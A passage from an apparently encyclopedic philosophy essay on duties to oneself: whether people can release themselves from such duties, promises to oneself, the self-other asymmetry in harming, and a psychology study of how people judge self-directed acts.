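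This matters because Schofield presents his theory as an improvement on those that say people can't waive duties to themselves. If his kind of release always comes at the wrong time, the duties he describes can't be waived either. He can't rely on Singer's point about the dead, that release need only be conceivable, because he would deny that Alan had a genuine duty if Alan could occupy both perspectives at once and release himself. I think this is the least damaging of the objections to Schofield, because he can give up the claim that his theory is an improvement and still explain why Alan can't release himself today.

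Another limit is that the theory works only if there is a later self with something to complain about. Baehni asks about a person who will soon die of an incurable disease, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about suicide, which leaves no later perspective from which to complain. Owen, the waiter who barked like a dog for a year's wages, is a harder case because he lives on and has no regrets. If he owed it to himself to refuse, it was not because his later self would object. So Schofield's theory about duties over time explains self-care better than self-respect.

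Schofield argues that a person can also owe himself duties at a single moment, because he has several roles. A philosopher who also plays chess may demand, as a chess player, that he leave his marking and go to the club. But Baehni points out that some people, like a monk perfectly content with a life of devotion, have no such conflicts. It would be strange if the monk owed himself nothing because he was at peace with himself. She adds that happiness and self-improvement are desirable from every perspective, so it is unclear which of his perspectives a person would owe them to.

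### The whole person

Kant's two senses of "I" and Schofield's perspectives both avoid Singer's contradiction by distinguishing the self that binds from the self that is bound. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, argues against this approach. If I owe my duties to a part of myself, they can protect only the interests of that part, but a person also has interests that go beyond those of the parts. For example, a man might start again every ten years, with a new city, new friends and a new trade, and enjoy each decade. He might still have wanted a friendship that lasted forty years or a piece of work that took thirty, which are goods of his life as a whole and not of any stage in it.

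Schofield could reply that he has been misunderstood. According to Baehni, he insists that perspectives are ways of looking at things, not little selves, and that it is always the whole person who stands in a moral relation to himself. But the later perspective is what puts the power of release out of reach, so he can't let the whole person hold that power now. If Leuenberger is right, Nadia owes it to her whole self to stop drinking, and her whole self is present when she opens the bottle, so no absent party has to release her. She would then be bound only if nobody may cancel this duty, or if a person can be bound by a duty that she is free to cancel but hasn't.

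## Can a duty bind you if you are free to cancel it?

A student who enrols in a class has to attend and take part until she signs the form to drop it. She could have signed it on the first day, but that doesn't mean she never had to attend. Muñoz, who borrows the example from the philosopher Kyle Fruh, uses it against Singer's premise that nobody can release himself from a duty. If Muñoz is right, Nadia may have a duty to herself to stop drinking even though she is free to cancel it, and it binds her until she does.

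### Bound until released

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the same point about Hobbes's king, who Hobbes thought was never subject to his own ban on hunting because he could repeal it. Cohen replied that a law that applies to everyone applies to the lawmaker too: "it indeed binds me, as long as I do not repeal it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A king who hunts without first repealing the ban breaks the law, even if he could have repealed it the day before. Cohen allowed that the power of repeal makes some difference, since someone who can free himself whenever he likes can't complain that he is unfree.

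To show that there is no contradiction here, Muñoz translates Hobbes's principle into deontic logic, the logic of what people must and may do. If ◊p means that p is permissible, the principle is ◊◊p → ◊p, which says that if you may make an act permissible, the act is already permissible. But suppose your neighbour Carol would lend you her bicycle if you asked. You may ask her, and her agreement would make it permissible to ride the bicycle to work. Riding off without asking is still wrong, so the principle is false.

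The case of Carol's bicycle involves two people, however, and Carol is the one who releases you. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, argues that people can also end some of their own duties to others. Paula and John agree to sleep with nobody else. Paula owes this to John, who may blame her if she cheats, but she can end the arrangement without his agreement by telling him it is over. Molina compares a promise to a lock with one key, which the other person holds, whereas Paula and John each have a key. Similarly, a member of a political party must not plot with its opponents but can resign.

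Molina rejects the objection that Paula only gives John an overwhelming reason to release her, because Paula does not see herself as asking for anything. This seems right, since few people would think that she still owed John fidelity if he refused. So Singer was mistaken to think that people can never release themselves from a duty. But Paula has to tell John before she is free. If she says nothing and sleeps with someone else, she has cheated on him. When a person owes a duty to himself, it is much harder to say how ending the duty would differ from violating it.

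In a 2017 paper, Tim Oakley argued that people can release themselves from a duty no matter whom they owe it to. As *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* explains, Oakley thinks that each of us has a moral right to direct his own life, so we can change what we ought to do on balance by deciding what to do. Suppose Ben has told Ana that he will return her umbrella on Sunday. She has two others, and the forecast is dry. If he decides to spend Sunday walking in the hills instead, his right to direct his own life may outweigh a duty this weak.

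But outweighing a duty does not release someone from it. Ben still owes Ana her five dollars when he needs them for a taxi, and he seems to owe her the umbrella in the same way. Muñoz makes a different objection, that Oakley defends only duties that concern oneself, not duties owed to oneself.

### The friend who always lets you off

Muñoz defends duties to ourselves that we can cancel. He accepts the Self-Other Symmetry, so he thinks Nadia has a right against herself not to be harmed, just as she has one against her dentist. She gives up her right against the dentist by agreeing to the drill. Muñoz thinks that when she chooses to harm herself, she also agrees to it, so she gives up her right against herself whenever she chooses to act against it.

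Muñoz calls such rights "finkish", a word philosophers use for a property that vanishes in the conditions that would reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a glass that is fragile but never breaks, because it turns to stone whenever something is about to strike it.

Such rights are odd, but Muñoz thinks some ordinary duties to other people are just as odd. He imagines promising a friend a lift home from the airport. He knows that if he phones to ask, his friend will gladly release him from the promise and find another way home. He owes his friend the lift, but he thinks this gives him no reason to drive to the airport, because he could just as well phone. It only gives him a reason not to leave his friend stranded. Similarly, he concedes, a duty to yourself that you can cancel gives you no reason to comply with it.

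He bases this concession on a principle he calls Stability, which he traces to Thomas Nagel. According to Stability, a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on your not doing it. Suppose Nadia's duty gives her a reason to leave the bottle alone only if she is going to leave it alone anyway. Then that supposed reason could never stop her from drinking, so by this principle it is not a reason.

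Schaab replies that the friend's lift passes this test. The duty disappears if Muñoz phones, but not if he merely fails to turn up. If he stays at home, his friend will be left waiting outside the terminal and can fairly complain. So the duty gives him a reason to drive rather than do nothing, even if it gives him no reason to drive rather than phone.

Schaab is right about this, so the comparison fails where Muñoz needs it most. Muñoz can drive, phone, or do neither, and his duty rules out doing neither. But on his view Nadia has only two options. She can leave the bottle shut, or she can open it and thereby release herself, so her duty rules out nothing she could choose to do.

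### The keys to the handcuffs

Schofield thinks that Nadia could owe a duty to her later self, but he objects to duties that she could cancel now. He compares a person with such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Unlike a prisoner whose guard has the keys, she can decide whether the handcuffs hold her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees no reason to call such things duties.

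Muñoz could answer with an image he takes from Hill. If you were tied up with ropes that would fall off at your slightest movement, you would still be tied up until you moved. Schofield grants that such ropes may in some sense constrain a person. But they never stop anyone from doing anything, and neither does a duty that disappears as soon as its holder decides to break it.

It is also hard to see how anyone could be to blame for breaking such a duty. Schaab quotes Stephen Darwall's remark that it makes no sense to blame someone for an act and then add that he had sufficient reason to do it. If Nadia's duty never gives her a reason not to drink, she cannot sensibly blame herself for drinking. Muñoz thinks rights against oneself still matter, because they let us refuse to make sacrifices for others. But even if he is right, a right to refuse such sacrifices does not require Nadia to stop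 drinking.

Schaab has two replies to Schofield's comparison of a duty you can cancel to handcuffs you can unlock. The first is that a prisoner with the keys is still in handcuffs, even if they restrain her less. This is true but doesn't help much, since the handcuffs restrain her only because unlocking them takes time and effort, and changing one's mind takes no effort. The second reply, that releasing oneself from a duty may not be easy, is better. If the key worked only when the prisoner was sober and calm, the handcuffs would hold her when she most needed them to.

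### Bravado and careful thought

Yuliya Kanygina, in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, says that we can release ourselves from duties but cannot simply opt out of them. Releasing someone is like consenting, because both make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. If Ana is drunk or confused when she tells Ben to forget his debt, he still owes it. But if she is thinking clearly, she can cancel the debt even when she badly needs the money, so the power to release does not depend on whether using it is good for her. Kanygina concludes that this power comes from autonomy, the ability to reflect on one's own motives and endorse or reject them. A release that a person doesn't endorse on reflection therefore has no effect.

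The same should hold when people release themselves. Kanygina describes a medical student who wants his senior colleagues to take him seriously. In a fit of bravado, he injects himself with an experimental drug, which gives him severe, lasting migraines. He knew the risks, and he knew that his colleagues would not admire such recklessness. The project's leading scientist injects herself with the same drug because she believes she is one test away from a breakthrough and can't bear to wait for a volunteer. She has thought about the danger and acts on commitments she would defend if asked. According to Kanygina, the scientist has released herself from the duty not to harm herself needlessly, and the student has broken it.

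So Kanygina, unlike Muñoz, can distinguish release from breach. But if people break duties to themselves only when they fail to act autonomously, perhaps they are never responsible for doing so. Kanygina answers that weakness and carelessness are not usually excuses. We do not excuse an adulterer for being weak-willed, or a friend for carelessly forgetting an important promise. Linda, who has diabetes, eats cake after asking herself what harm a piece or two could do, though she knows the answer. Her later guilt seems appropriate. Someone who acts under hypnosis or extreme duress does have an excuse, and so might Nadia if her drinking is an illness.

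The account has more difficulty with people who wrong themselves wholeheartedly. Owen, the waiter who barked like a dog for a year's wages, weighed the offer, took it and never regretted it. If reflective endorsement is enough, he released himself. Kanygina doubts that it always is. She thinks a person might be permitted to suffer brain damage to save a battalion of soldiers, but doubts that he may do so to save somebody else's finger, however carefully he has considered it. This is plausible, but it means that in serious cases release also requires a good reason. We would then need something beyond the idea of release to decide whether a year's wages is a good enough reason to crawl round a restaurant.

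Anyone who believes in the Self-Other Symmetry has to accept some condition of this kind, since a patient's consent counts only if he understands what he is agreeing to and nobody has forced him. In the paper about the airport, Muñoz says both that deciding to harm oneself entails consent and that we can release ourselves if we take the choice seriously and have decent reasons. These claims conflict, because people often harm themselves without taking the choice seriously. Muñoz later accepts such a condition in *Wronging Oneself*, where he and Baron-Schmitt hold that only a valid decision waives a right, and that a decision can be invalid because the person is incompetent, ill-informed or coerced.

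### The philosopher and the gamer

Schaab thinks release must also come from the right perspective, which may belong to one of a person's roles rather than to a time in his life. Suppose he wants to play video games but has a paper to finish. As a philosopher he can demand that he work on the paper, so only as a philosopher can he let himself off. His wish to play video games doesn't count as a reason for release, because he doesn't have that wish *as a philosopher*. He might still release himself for a reason that a philosopher could have, such as discovering that the paper's main argument fails.

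Schaab defends this with a series of cases, starting from Schofield's view that I can owe it to my later self to finish the paper. If my later self could travel back in time and release me, the duty would still bind me until he did, just as a duty to a friend binds me although the friend could visit and release me. It should make no difference if my later self sent his answer by telepathy instead. The last case replaces my later self with the philosopher in me, whose answer I also learn directly through my own thoughts. Schaab argues that if the earlier duties bind me, this one does too, although I owe it to my present self and can waive it.

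This argument works only for people who accept its starting point, and Schaab himself has raised serious objections to duties to later selves. Even Schofield could resist the last step. The later self who sends the telepathic message has lived through the missed deadline, and I have not. But the philosopher and the gamer are the same man on the same afternoon, and Schofield would say that he has a single will and can answer as he likes.

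Kanygina adds that most people try to fit their interests together rather than bargain between them. She also asks what makes the philosopher's demand legitimate. If it is his commitment to philosophy, then only people who have made commitments have such duties, and those duties would not include a general duty not to harm oneself. Leuenberger's objection to dividing the self applies here too. Schaab, like Schofield, could answer that the perspectives in his account are only ways of looking at a choice, but then he has to explain why the man who looks at the choice as a philosopher may not consider how tired he is.

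### Francis blames himself

We can test these accounts on Schaab's example of Francis, who blames himself for destroying his painting to win his brother George's approval. Muñoz's original view makes his self-blame hard to understand. Francis waived his right that he not destroy the painting when he chose to destroy it, so he has nothing to blame himself for, though he may wish he had the painting back. The later requirement that the decision be valid doesn't obviously help, because Francis was sober, knew what he was doing and acted without threats.

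Kanygina can explain the blame better. If Francis, on reflection, rejects his craving for George's approval, then he was like the medical student and never released himself. But this condition looks too strict when we apply it to other people. Suppose George had held the match and Francis, out of the same craving, had told him to go ahead. On Kanygina's account, George would have burned the painting without valid consent. Most of us would say that George was cruel, but not that he lacked permission. Kanygina could reply that George is not to blame if he reasonably believed that Francis meant it, and she accepts that the parallel between consenting to others and consenting to oneself has limits. But the more she relies on those limits, the less our existing views about consent support her account.

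She also has trouble with a more thoughtful Francis, who considers the matter for a month and decides that he cares more about George's good opinion than about any picture. He might still blame himself years later. Schaab can say that this Francis was also wrong to destroy the painting, because he could release himself only as a painter, and he wanted George's approval as a brother. Schaab can also explain why painters may destroy work they think is bad, since that is a painter's reason.

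However, the role of painter doesn't seem essential to the case. A clerk might burn his late mother's letters because his brother sneers at him for keeping them. He would have the same grounds as Francis for blaming himself, though none of his roles, except perhaps that of a son, forbids burning the letters. Both men are troubled that they let someone who despised them decide what was worth keeping. Hill could explain this as a failure of self-respect, and a defender of duties that nobody can cancel could add that neither man had the power to release himself. Francis's self-blame is therefore evidence against automatic release, but it supports duties we cannot cancel at least as well as it supports duties that are hard to cancel.

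### Promises to oneself

Promises are a better test of self-release, because the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. Hill (2012), in *Promises to oneself*, notes that some philosophers use promises to oneself to ridicule duties to oneself. The example of promising myself a treat and then not taking it proves little. I am not to blame, but neither is Ben if he promises Ana an ice cream and doesn't buy it because she doesn't want one. Promises to do something difficult would be a fairer test.

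Singer thought that a promise to oneself only expresses determination, since one could cancel it at will. Habib (2009), in *Promises to the Self*, argues that such promises can be genuine. He says an army paymaster owes herself her pay on payday just as literally as she owes the other soldiers theirs. This example gives his argument little help, because the army owes the money and the paymaster only hands it over. Habib is more persuasive about the power to release someone from a promise. The Prindle Institute (2019), an ethics centre, quotes his view that this power "adds flexibility and power to the practice of promising". We would make fewer promises to our friends if they could never let us off, and we don't think their power to do so makes those promises empty.

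Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, likewise holds that a person who makes a promise to herself is bound until she releases herself. She thinks the real difficulty is distinguishing releasing oneself from breaking the promise, and that philosophers can overcome it. In her view, such promises matter because they help us have effective authority over our own lives. Someone who makes one stakes that authority on keeping it, much as people used to swear on their honour.

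Suppose that on New Year's Day Nadia promises herself not to drink until Easter. On 9 January, after a miserable day, she opens a bottle. Singer would say that her determination has failed and that she owed herself nothing. On Muñoz's original view, she had a duty not to drink, but deciding to drink cancelled it, so she could not have broken her promise on purpose. Neither can explain why she might feel, as she pours, that she is letting herself down, except by calling her confused or foolish.

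On Kanygina's account, the promise still binds her on 9 January if she is drinking against her own judgment, but not if she had thought it over and decided to have a glass of champagne at her sister's wedding. Hill also allows people to release themselves when they learn something they could not have foreseen. Schaab gives the case of a man who promises himself to save for a laptop and then gets a pay rise. Nobody would accuse him of breaking his word if he bought the laptop at once.

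But suppose that in February Nadia calmly decides that sobriety is dull and she would rather drink. On Kanygina's account she may be free to, unless the harm is too serious for her endorsement to be enough. Yet many people make resolutions because they expect to change their minds. If Nadia had made the promise to Joan, a calm change of mind would not have released her. A resolution that she must keep despite cravings, but may drop after calmly changing her mind, is weaker than a promise to a friend. It is also easier to evade because, as Linda's case shows, people can readily mistake a craving for a change of mind.

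Schaab can explain why Nadia's promise is harder to cancel. If she made it as a pianist, her new wish for an easier life does not release her, because that is not a reason she has as a pianist. But if she stops caring about the piano, Schaab must say either that she can escape the promise by giving up the role or that she is still bound by a role that means nothing to her. Many promises to oneself also belong to no particular role, such as a resolution to floss or to look at one's phone less.

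Rosati's account applies to resolutions of every kind, and it explains why breaking them matters. If Nadia keeps breaking promises to herself, she will stop believing them and lose a useful way of controlling her conduct. But this sounds like a prudential reason to keep her promises, and to make fewer of them. To show that she wrongs herself on 9 January, Rosati also needs the claim that Nadia's authority over her life entitles her to her own obedience, even when she would rather not obey. Fruh makes the weaker claim that a person who dissolves her promises too easily may show a lack of "moral fiber". This could be true even if Nadia has validly released herself every time, and Aristotle could have made the same criticism of her character without supposing that she owed herself anything.

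## Why may we harm ourselves in ways we may not harm others?

Whatever Nadia owes herself, she seems free to do things to her own body that nobody else may do to it. She may drink until her head aches, but Ben may not slip vodka into her orange juice to give her a headache. Similarly, you may think me odd if I pinch my own arm for no reason, but I owe you an apology if I pinch yours.

A person may give up a large benefit so that a stranger can have a small one, but may not force someone else to make the same sacrifice. Kanygina illustrates this with Walter Fane, the bacteriologist in Somerset Maugham's novel *The Painted Veil*, who goes to fight a cholera epidemic in China and dies of the disease. His death makes us admire him more, but we would admire him less if his treatment had saved his patients and ruined their kidneys. Philosophers call this difference the self-other asymmetry.

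Fane's life matters as much as anyone else's, so it is hard to see why the same harm should be a serious wrong when he does it to a patient but no wrong at all when he does it to himself.

### Sider's two totals

The puzzle is hardest for utilitarians. On a simple version of their theory, an act is right if no alternative would produce a greater total of pleasure minus pain. Sider (1993) tests this in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* with two characters, Gallant and Goofus. Gallant would get five units of pleasure from a film and none from an evening at home, but he doesn't feel like going out and stays in. In another case, Gallant would love to see the film, but Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use and tears it up out of spite. In both cases the total is five if Gallant sees the film and zero if he doesn't, so a utilitarian has to judge the two choices alike, though most of us think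 only Goofus does wrong.

Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences rather than pleasure, and they can say that Gallant did what was best by staying in, because in the first case he did not want to go. So Sider changes the case so that Gallant badly wants to see the film but stays at home anyway. This is strange and perhaps irrational, but it still doesn't seem wrong, whereas Goofus would be wrong to keep him at home.

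A utilitarian could instead tell each of us to ignore our own pleasure and pain and do what is best for everyone else. But suppose Sider can spare you a slight inconvenience only by suffering great pain himself. On this view, he must suffer it, because his own pain doesn't count. Sider thinks doing so would be permissible but foolish, and that nobody could require it of him.

He therefore proposes calculating two totals for each option, one for everybody and one for everybody except the person choosing. One option outranks another only if it is better on both totals, and an act is right if no alternative outranks it.

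| Who chooses | Option | Total for everybody | Total without the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallant | Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Gallant | See the film | +5 | 0 |
| Goofus | Tear up Gallant's ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Goofus | Give Gallant the ticket | +5 | +5 |
| Sider | Let you be inconvenienced | −1 | −1 |
| Sider | Suffer great pain to spare you | −20 | 0 |

For Gallant, seeing the film is better on the total that includes his own welfare but not on the total that leaves it out, so neither option outranks the other and he may do as he likes. Goofus must give away the ticket because doing so is better on both totals. In Sider's own case, sparing himself the pain is better on the first total and sparing you the inconvenience is better on the second, so he may do either.

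Sider's rule does less well when a sacrifice would do a lot of good. Suppose that if you gave a kidney to a stranger, you would lose 10 units of well-being and the stranger would gain 100. Giving would produce a total gain of 90 counting you and 100 not counting you, while keeping the kidney would produce no gain either way, so the rule requires you to give. It lets you put yourself first only when you would lose at least as much as others would gain, but most people think you may keep your kidney even when a stranger needs it much more.

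Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, argues that Sider's rule fails and that no recognisably act-utilitarian theory can accommodate the asymmetry. Ashford, in *A Response to Splawn*, partly defends Sider. She thinks the rule achieves his aim of making us maximise everyone's welfare except our own, but agrees that it fails to capture some of our basic intuitions about the difference between ourselves and others.

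Suppose Ana has a concert ticket that would give her 20 units of pleasure but her neighbour Carol only one. Ana decides to give it to Carol anyway, and asks Ben to put it through Carol's door. On Sider's rule, Ana may give the ticket away but Ben may not deliver it, because total welfare is higher if Ana keeps it, whether or not Ben's own welfare is counted. Yet Ben does nothing wrong by delivering it at Ana's request. Whether Ana has agreed to the loss seems to matter, and not whether she brings it about herself.

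### Is the self special?

Michael Stocker rejected this explanation in *Agent and other* (1976), arguing that causing oneself pain is not wrong even when, because of ignorance, one has done nothing that could count as waiving a right. Slote also rejected it, in *Morality and self-other asymmetry* (1984). He later pointed out that we distinguish between carelessly harming ourselves and carelessly harming someone else, although the victim has not agreed to the harm in either case.

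If consent does not explain the asymmetry, perhaps it is a basic fact that morality treats the self differently, though Slote admitted that this is hard to justify. Our obligations usually weaken as people become more distant from us, so we owe more to our children than to strangers. Nobody is closer to me than I am, yet on Slote's account of common sense I have no direct obligation to look after my own interests.

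Ogien (2008), in *Self-Other Asymmetry*, thinks the asymmetry needs no explanation. He says Van Gogh would have acted immorally if he had cut off a passer-by's ear, but that cutting off his own was only crazy. Ogien holds that harm to oneself is morally indifferent, and he treats this as an intuition we can use to test moral theories. He accepts Slote's point about carelessness as proof that the intuition does not depend on consent.

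### Cases that differ in only one way

In "Wronging Oneself" (2024), Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt defend the Self-Other Symmetry, on which I have a right against myself not to be pinched, just as I have one against you. They agree that I do no wrong when I pinch my own arm, but they deny that we learn anything about the self by comparing this with a pinch that takes you by surprise. Similarly, if you are allergic to lavender and I am not, I may spray lavender oil around myself but not around you because of your allergy.

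To show that the self is special, we would need a minimal pair, meaning two cases whose only relevant difference is whether a person does something to himself or to someone else. Pinching myself and pinching you are not such a pair, because I chose my pinch and you had no say in yours. We should instead compare pinching myself with pinching you after you have agreed to it. Pinching you would still be pointless, but it would not violate your rights, and the moral difference between the two pinches disappears.

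They also argue that their view is simpler. A theory on which everyone has rights against everyone except Justin Bieber would contain fewer rights than one without the exception, but it would make an extra distinction that it could not justify. They think a theory on which I have rights against everyone except myself has the same fault. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody thinks that being Justin Bieber could matter morally, while being the person who makes the decision might. But it puts pressure on Slote and Ogien to explain why being that person matters.

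Kanygina makes a similar argument in *The Presumption of Duties to Oneself*, which puts the burden of proof on those who would leave the agent out of morality. The obvious evidence for their view is that we may harm ourselves in ways we may not harm others. She replies, as she does about sacrifice, that we judge self-harm leniently only because we assume that the agent consents, so the asymmetry does not show that the agent matters less.

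In her earlier dissertation, Kanygina also argues that denying moral weight to an agent's own welfare would have strange results. In her example, Green and Brown are trapped under a collapsed building, and Brown is unconscious. Green can free them both by cutting off either her own leg or Brown's finger. If only Brown's welfare counted morally, morality would favour Green cutting off her own leg. Yet most of us think that she may cut off Brown's finger to save her leg.

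Ogien can resist Kanygina's presumption. He takes the narrow view of morality and thinks impartiality applies only within its limits, so a person can treat all others impartially and leave himself out. Kanygina can fairly reply that this is the very exclusion she wanted him to justify. Still, her presumption supports something weaker than a duty to oneself. A utilitarian who counts his own toothache exactly as much as a stranger's has not excluded himself, but he need not think he owes it to himself to have the tooth treated.

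### When consent is missing or defective

If consent explains the asymmetry, the asymmetry should disappear when consent is present in both cases or absent from both. Most of "Wronging Oneself" discusses cases in which it seems to persist.

One problem with explaining this by consent is that we rarely give ourselves permission. I may not pour hot coffee into your mouth unless you agree, and some philosophers think that an unspoken willingness is not enough. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt answer that people can also waive their rights by deciding something together. If we decide that you will look after my house while I am away, you don't violate my rights by going in. Similarly, tango partners don't ask permission before each twirl, because they are already dancing together. When I drink my coffee, I am the only person involved and I have made the decision, so no one's agreement is missing. This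 also explains Gallant's evenings, since he decided to stay at home himself, whereas Goofus decided for him.

Drunkenness makes decisions less reliable, so a man who sleeps with a very drunk woman may wrong her even if she said yes. Yet few people think they wrong themselves by masturbating when drunk. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt argue that these cases differ in more than the number of people. In the usual example, the man has put pressure on the woman, she bitterly regrets what happened, and he can't be sure what she wants or when she would like to stop. A person alone is under no such pressure, knows roughly what she wants and stops when she chooses. A closer comparison is a honeymoon couple who are both happily drunk and want the same things, and it is far from obvious that they wrong each other.

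This is persuasive about harmless acts, but the Symmetry is harder to accept for harmful ones. Suppose a drunk tattooist tattoos his own forehead and regrets it for years. If he would have wronged a drunk customer by doing the same, the Symmetry implies that he has wronged himself. Some will accept this, and others will say he has only been foolish.

Stocker's ignorant self-harmer raises a similar issue. Suppose you have developed an allergy to lavender but nobody knows it yet, and I put lavender oil in our diffuser. My act was wrong in light of all the facts, but not in light of my evidence, and you can't blame me for it. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt say the same of you if you put the oil in yourself. But if you had warned me several times and I hadn't bothered to listen, I would be to blame. They think that if you carelessly set off your own allergy, you violate your own right and have the same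 grounds for blaming yourself.

Slote and Ogien disagree with Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt here. Ogien thinks we excuse carelessness more easily when people harm only themselves. Neither side can point to a hidden difference in consent, because you didn't decide to be ill in either case. People do blame themselves for such mistakes, as the Symmetry implies, but they don't usually think they have violated anyone's rights. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt therefore show that their view is defensible here, but not that it fits common sense better than Slote's.

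People can also be ignorant of their own rights. Hill's Deferential Wife does whatever her husband wants, and in one version she thinks she isn't allowed to refuse. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt say her agreement is then invalid, so her husband wrongs her and she also wrongs herself, though she has an excuse if others taught her to think this. Hill had denied that a servile person strictly violates his own rights, but the Symmetry explains how he could.

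It explains only some cases of servility, however. Peter may know that he could object to the men at the club. Owen was sober, well informed and free to refuse when he agreed to crawl round the restaurant. If their decisions were valid, they waived whatever rights were at stake. To find fault with them, a defender of the Symmetry would have to say that some rights to decent treatment can't be waived, and specify which.

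Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt are open to rights of this kind, although the Symmetry does not depend on them. Such rights, if they exist, give rise to the last hard case. Carl Elliott thinks it can be praiseworthy for a patient to offer his heart to save another person, but wrong for a surgeon to take it. The patient seems able to do to himself what he can't authorise anyone else to do. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt answer that a surgeon can't be as sure as the donor himself that the donor means it and is of sound mind, and that such an offer is itself a reason for doubt. They think the donor's consent could be enough if the surgeon were certain, and that authority does not weaken as it spreads to others.

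They also imagine a donor who offers his healthy heart to a stranger with a mildly irregular heartbeat. They say that a surgeon who performed the transplant would be a murderer and the donor would wrong himself, however carefully the donor had thought about it. This is consistent, but it gives up part of what they set out to explain, the common-sense view that a person who accepts a terrible loss for a stranger's small gain is foolish but not immoral. On the Symmetry, that view can be true without exception only if a surgeon who takes a willing donor's heart for a trivial reason does not wrong him either.

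### May you keep your kidney?

The dispute also bears on heroic sacrifice. Suppose you have two healthy kidneys and a stranger needs one of them more than you do. Most people think giving it would be supererogatory, meaning good but not required. A theory has to explain both why you may refuse and why you may give.

On a common view, you may refuse to give away a kidney because people are allowed to give their own interests extra weight. In his 2019 dissertation, Muñoz objects that if your kidney matters more when you are choosing, it is unclear what is so good about giving it away, or why doing so isn't wrong. Defenders can reply that you may give your interests extra weight but don't have to. Muñoz thinks a better explanation is that the kidney is yours. That is why I may not take it against your will, and he asks why it should stop mattering when you are the one who decides.

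An older idea was that people need not be heroes because they owe it to themselves to avoid harm. Kant said that our esteem for a man who risks his life to save people from a shipwreck is weakened by the thought of his duty to himself. But this idea goes too far because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to make heroism wrong.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan considered an argument that seems to avoid this difficulty. Suppose that you have the same duties to yourself as to others, including a duty not to do harm, and that you can release yourself from them. Then you may give up your kidney, because you can consent, and the operation is like one on any willing donor. You may also keep it, because you can refuse to consent, and removing it would then be like stealing a kidney from an unwilling person. Kagan rejected the argument for several reasons. Muñoz objects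 that the difficulty returns if you refuse to consent and give the kidney anyway, since you would apparently be robbing yourself.

In Muñoz's own version, choosing to give the kidney waives your right to keep it, so you can't give it without your own consent. The right therefore never counts against giving. It only lets you refuse someone who demands the kidney, on the grounds that it is yours and you are not willing to part with it. Muñoz calls this a prerogative. Whether you have a prerogative also depends on the kind of sacrifice. If there are two babies in a burning building, you have a prerogative to stay outside, but if you go in, you have no prerogative to carry out one and leave the other for no reason.

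Muñoz now thinks that only a valid decision waives a right, so a woman who runs into the building without stopping to think might seem to wrong herself. He could reply that a quick decision can still be valid, and that everyone knows fire is dangerous. But if she badly misjudged the danger through carelessness, he might have to say that she wronged herself, even if she saved both children.

Schaab raises a more basic objection, that Muñoz's defence of refusing is circular. In Muñoz's example, Amanda could save Bert by letting her arm be crushed, but she refuses. She justifies this by saying that it is her body and she isn't willing to harm it. But her right not to be harmed by herself would disappear if she were willing, so she is defending her unwillingness by appealing to a right that depends on it. It is like refusing to enter a room because there is a bomb inside, when you know the bomb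 will defuse itself as soon as you open the door.

Muñoz grants that the reasoning is circular but thinks this harmless, because Amanda is defending a decision she has already made, not working out what to do. She has to show only that the decision was good enough, not that it was best. Schaab replies that she would then have to show that her decision not to waive her right was good enough, and on Muñoz's view that is the same decision. Muñoz also says that a bomb matters only because of what would happen if it went off, whereas we should respect a right for its own sake. But if Amanda had saved Bert, she would have waived the right, leaving nothing to respect. And if the right did count against saving him, it would make the sacrifice worse, a conclusion Muñoz wants to avoid.

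There is a further reason to think that Schaab is right. Suppose that Ben is now penniless and Ana is rich. She still has a right to her five dollars, and he may not keep them without her permission, but perhaps she ought to let him off. Her right explains why the decision is hers, but it does not show that either choice is permissible. Similarly, your right to your kidney explains why I may not take it from you. Someone who thinks you ought to give it to the stranger can agree that it is yours and that the stranger therefore has to ask.

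## Do people in fact treat what they do to themselves as a moral matter?

Slote and Ogien claim that common sense sees no moral wrong in harming oneself, while Metz points to people who feel guilty about how they have treated themselves. All three rely mainly on their own sense of what people think. Psychologists have asked larger numbers of people about such questions, and their results give each side some support.

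### Punching someone else and punching oneself

Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013), in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, recruited 410 Americans online and kept the answers of the 331 who passed an attention check. Each participant read four short descriptions of someone doing something bad, such as a man punching someone in the ribs. The researchers varied whether the act caused physical harm or involved something like contact with bodily fluids, whether the character did it to another person or to himself, and whether he meant to. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, or how immoral the character was, on a seven-point scale.

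Participants rated the wrongness of acts against others at 4.7 on average and acts against oneself at 3.5, so they were less harsh about what people did to themselves. They rated things the character did to himself on purpose at 4.0, nearly a point higher than the 3.1 they gave to things he did to himself by accident. This difference is better evidence that people think some acts against oneself wrong than the fact that 3.5 is well above the bottom of the scale. The accidents also scored above the bottom, and it is hard to believe that many people think such accidents immoral. Some participants may have avoided the lowest number simply because a researcher had asked them how wrong something was.

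Participants also rated how damaging each act was, how angry and how disgusted it made them, and how far it violated "the natural order of things". The researchers combined damage and anger into a harm score, and disgust and unnaturalness into an impurity score. Acts against oneself scored higher for impurity (4.4) than for harm (3.9). Acts against others scored almost the same on both, at 4.9 and 4.8. The two scores tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers found acts against others to be mainly harmful only after removing this overlap.

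These results are awkward for many defenders of duties to oneself. Kant's rule against selling a tooth depended on ideas about natural purposes, and Timmermann advises dropping the examples that rest on such ideas. If people condemn acts against oneself because the acts seem unnatural, they agree with the part of Kant that his defenders would rather leave out. But someone who thinks an act is degrading may also report disgust, and the researchers' questions do not separate that reaction from a belief that the act is unnatural.

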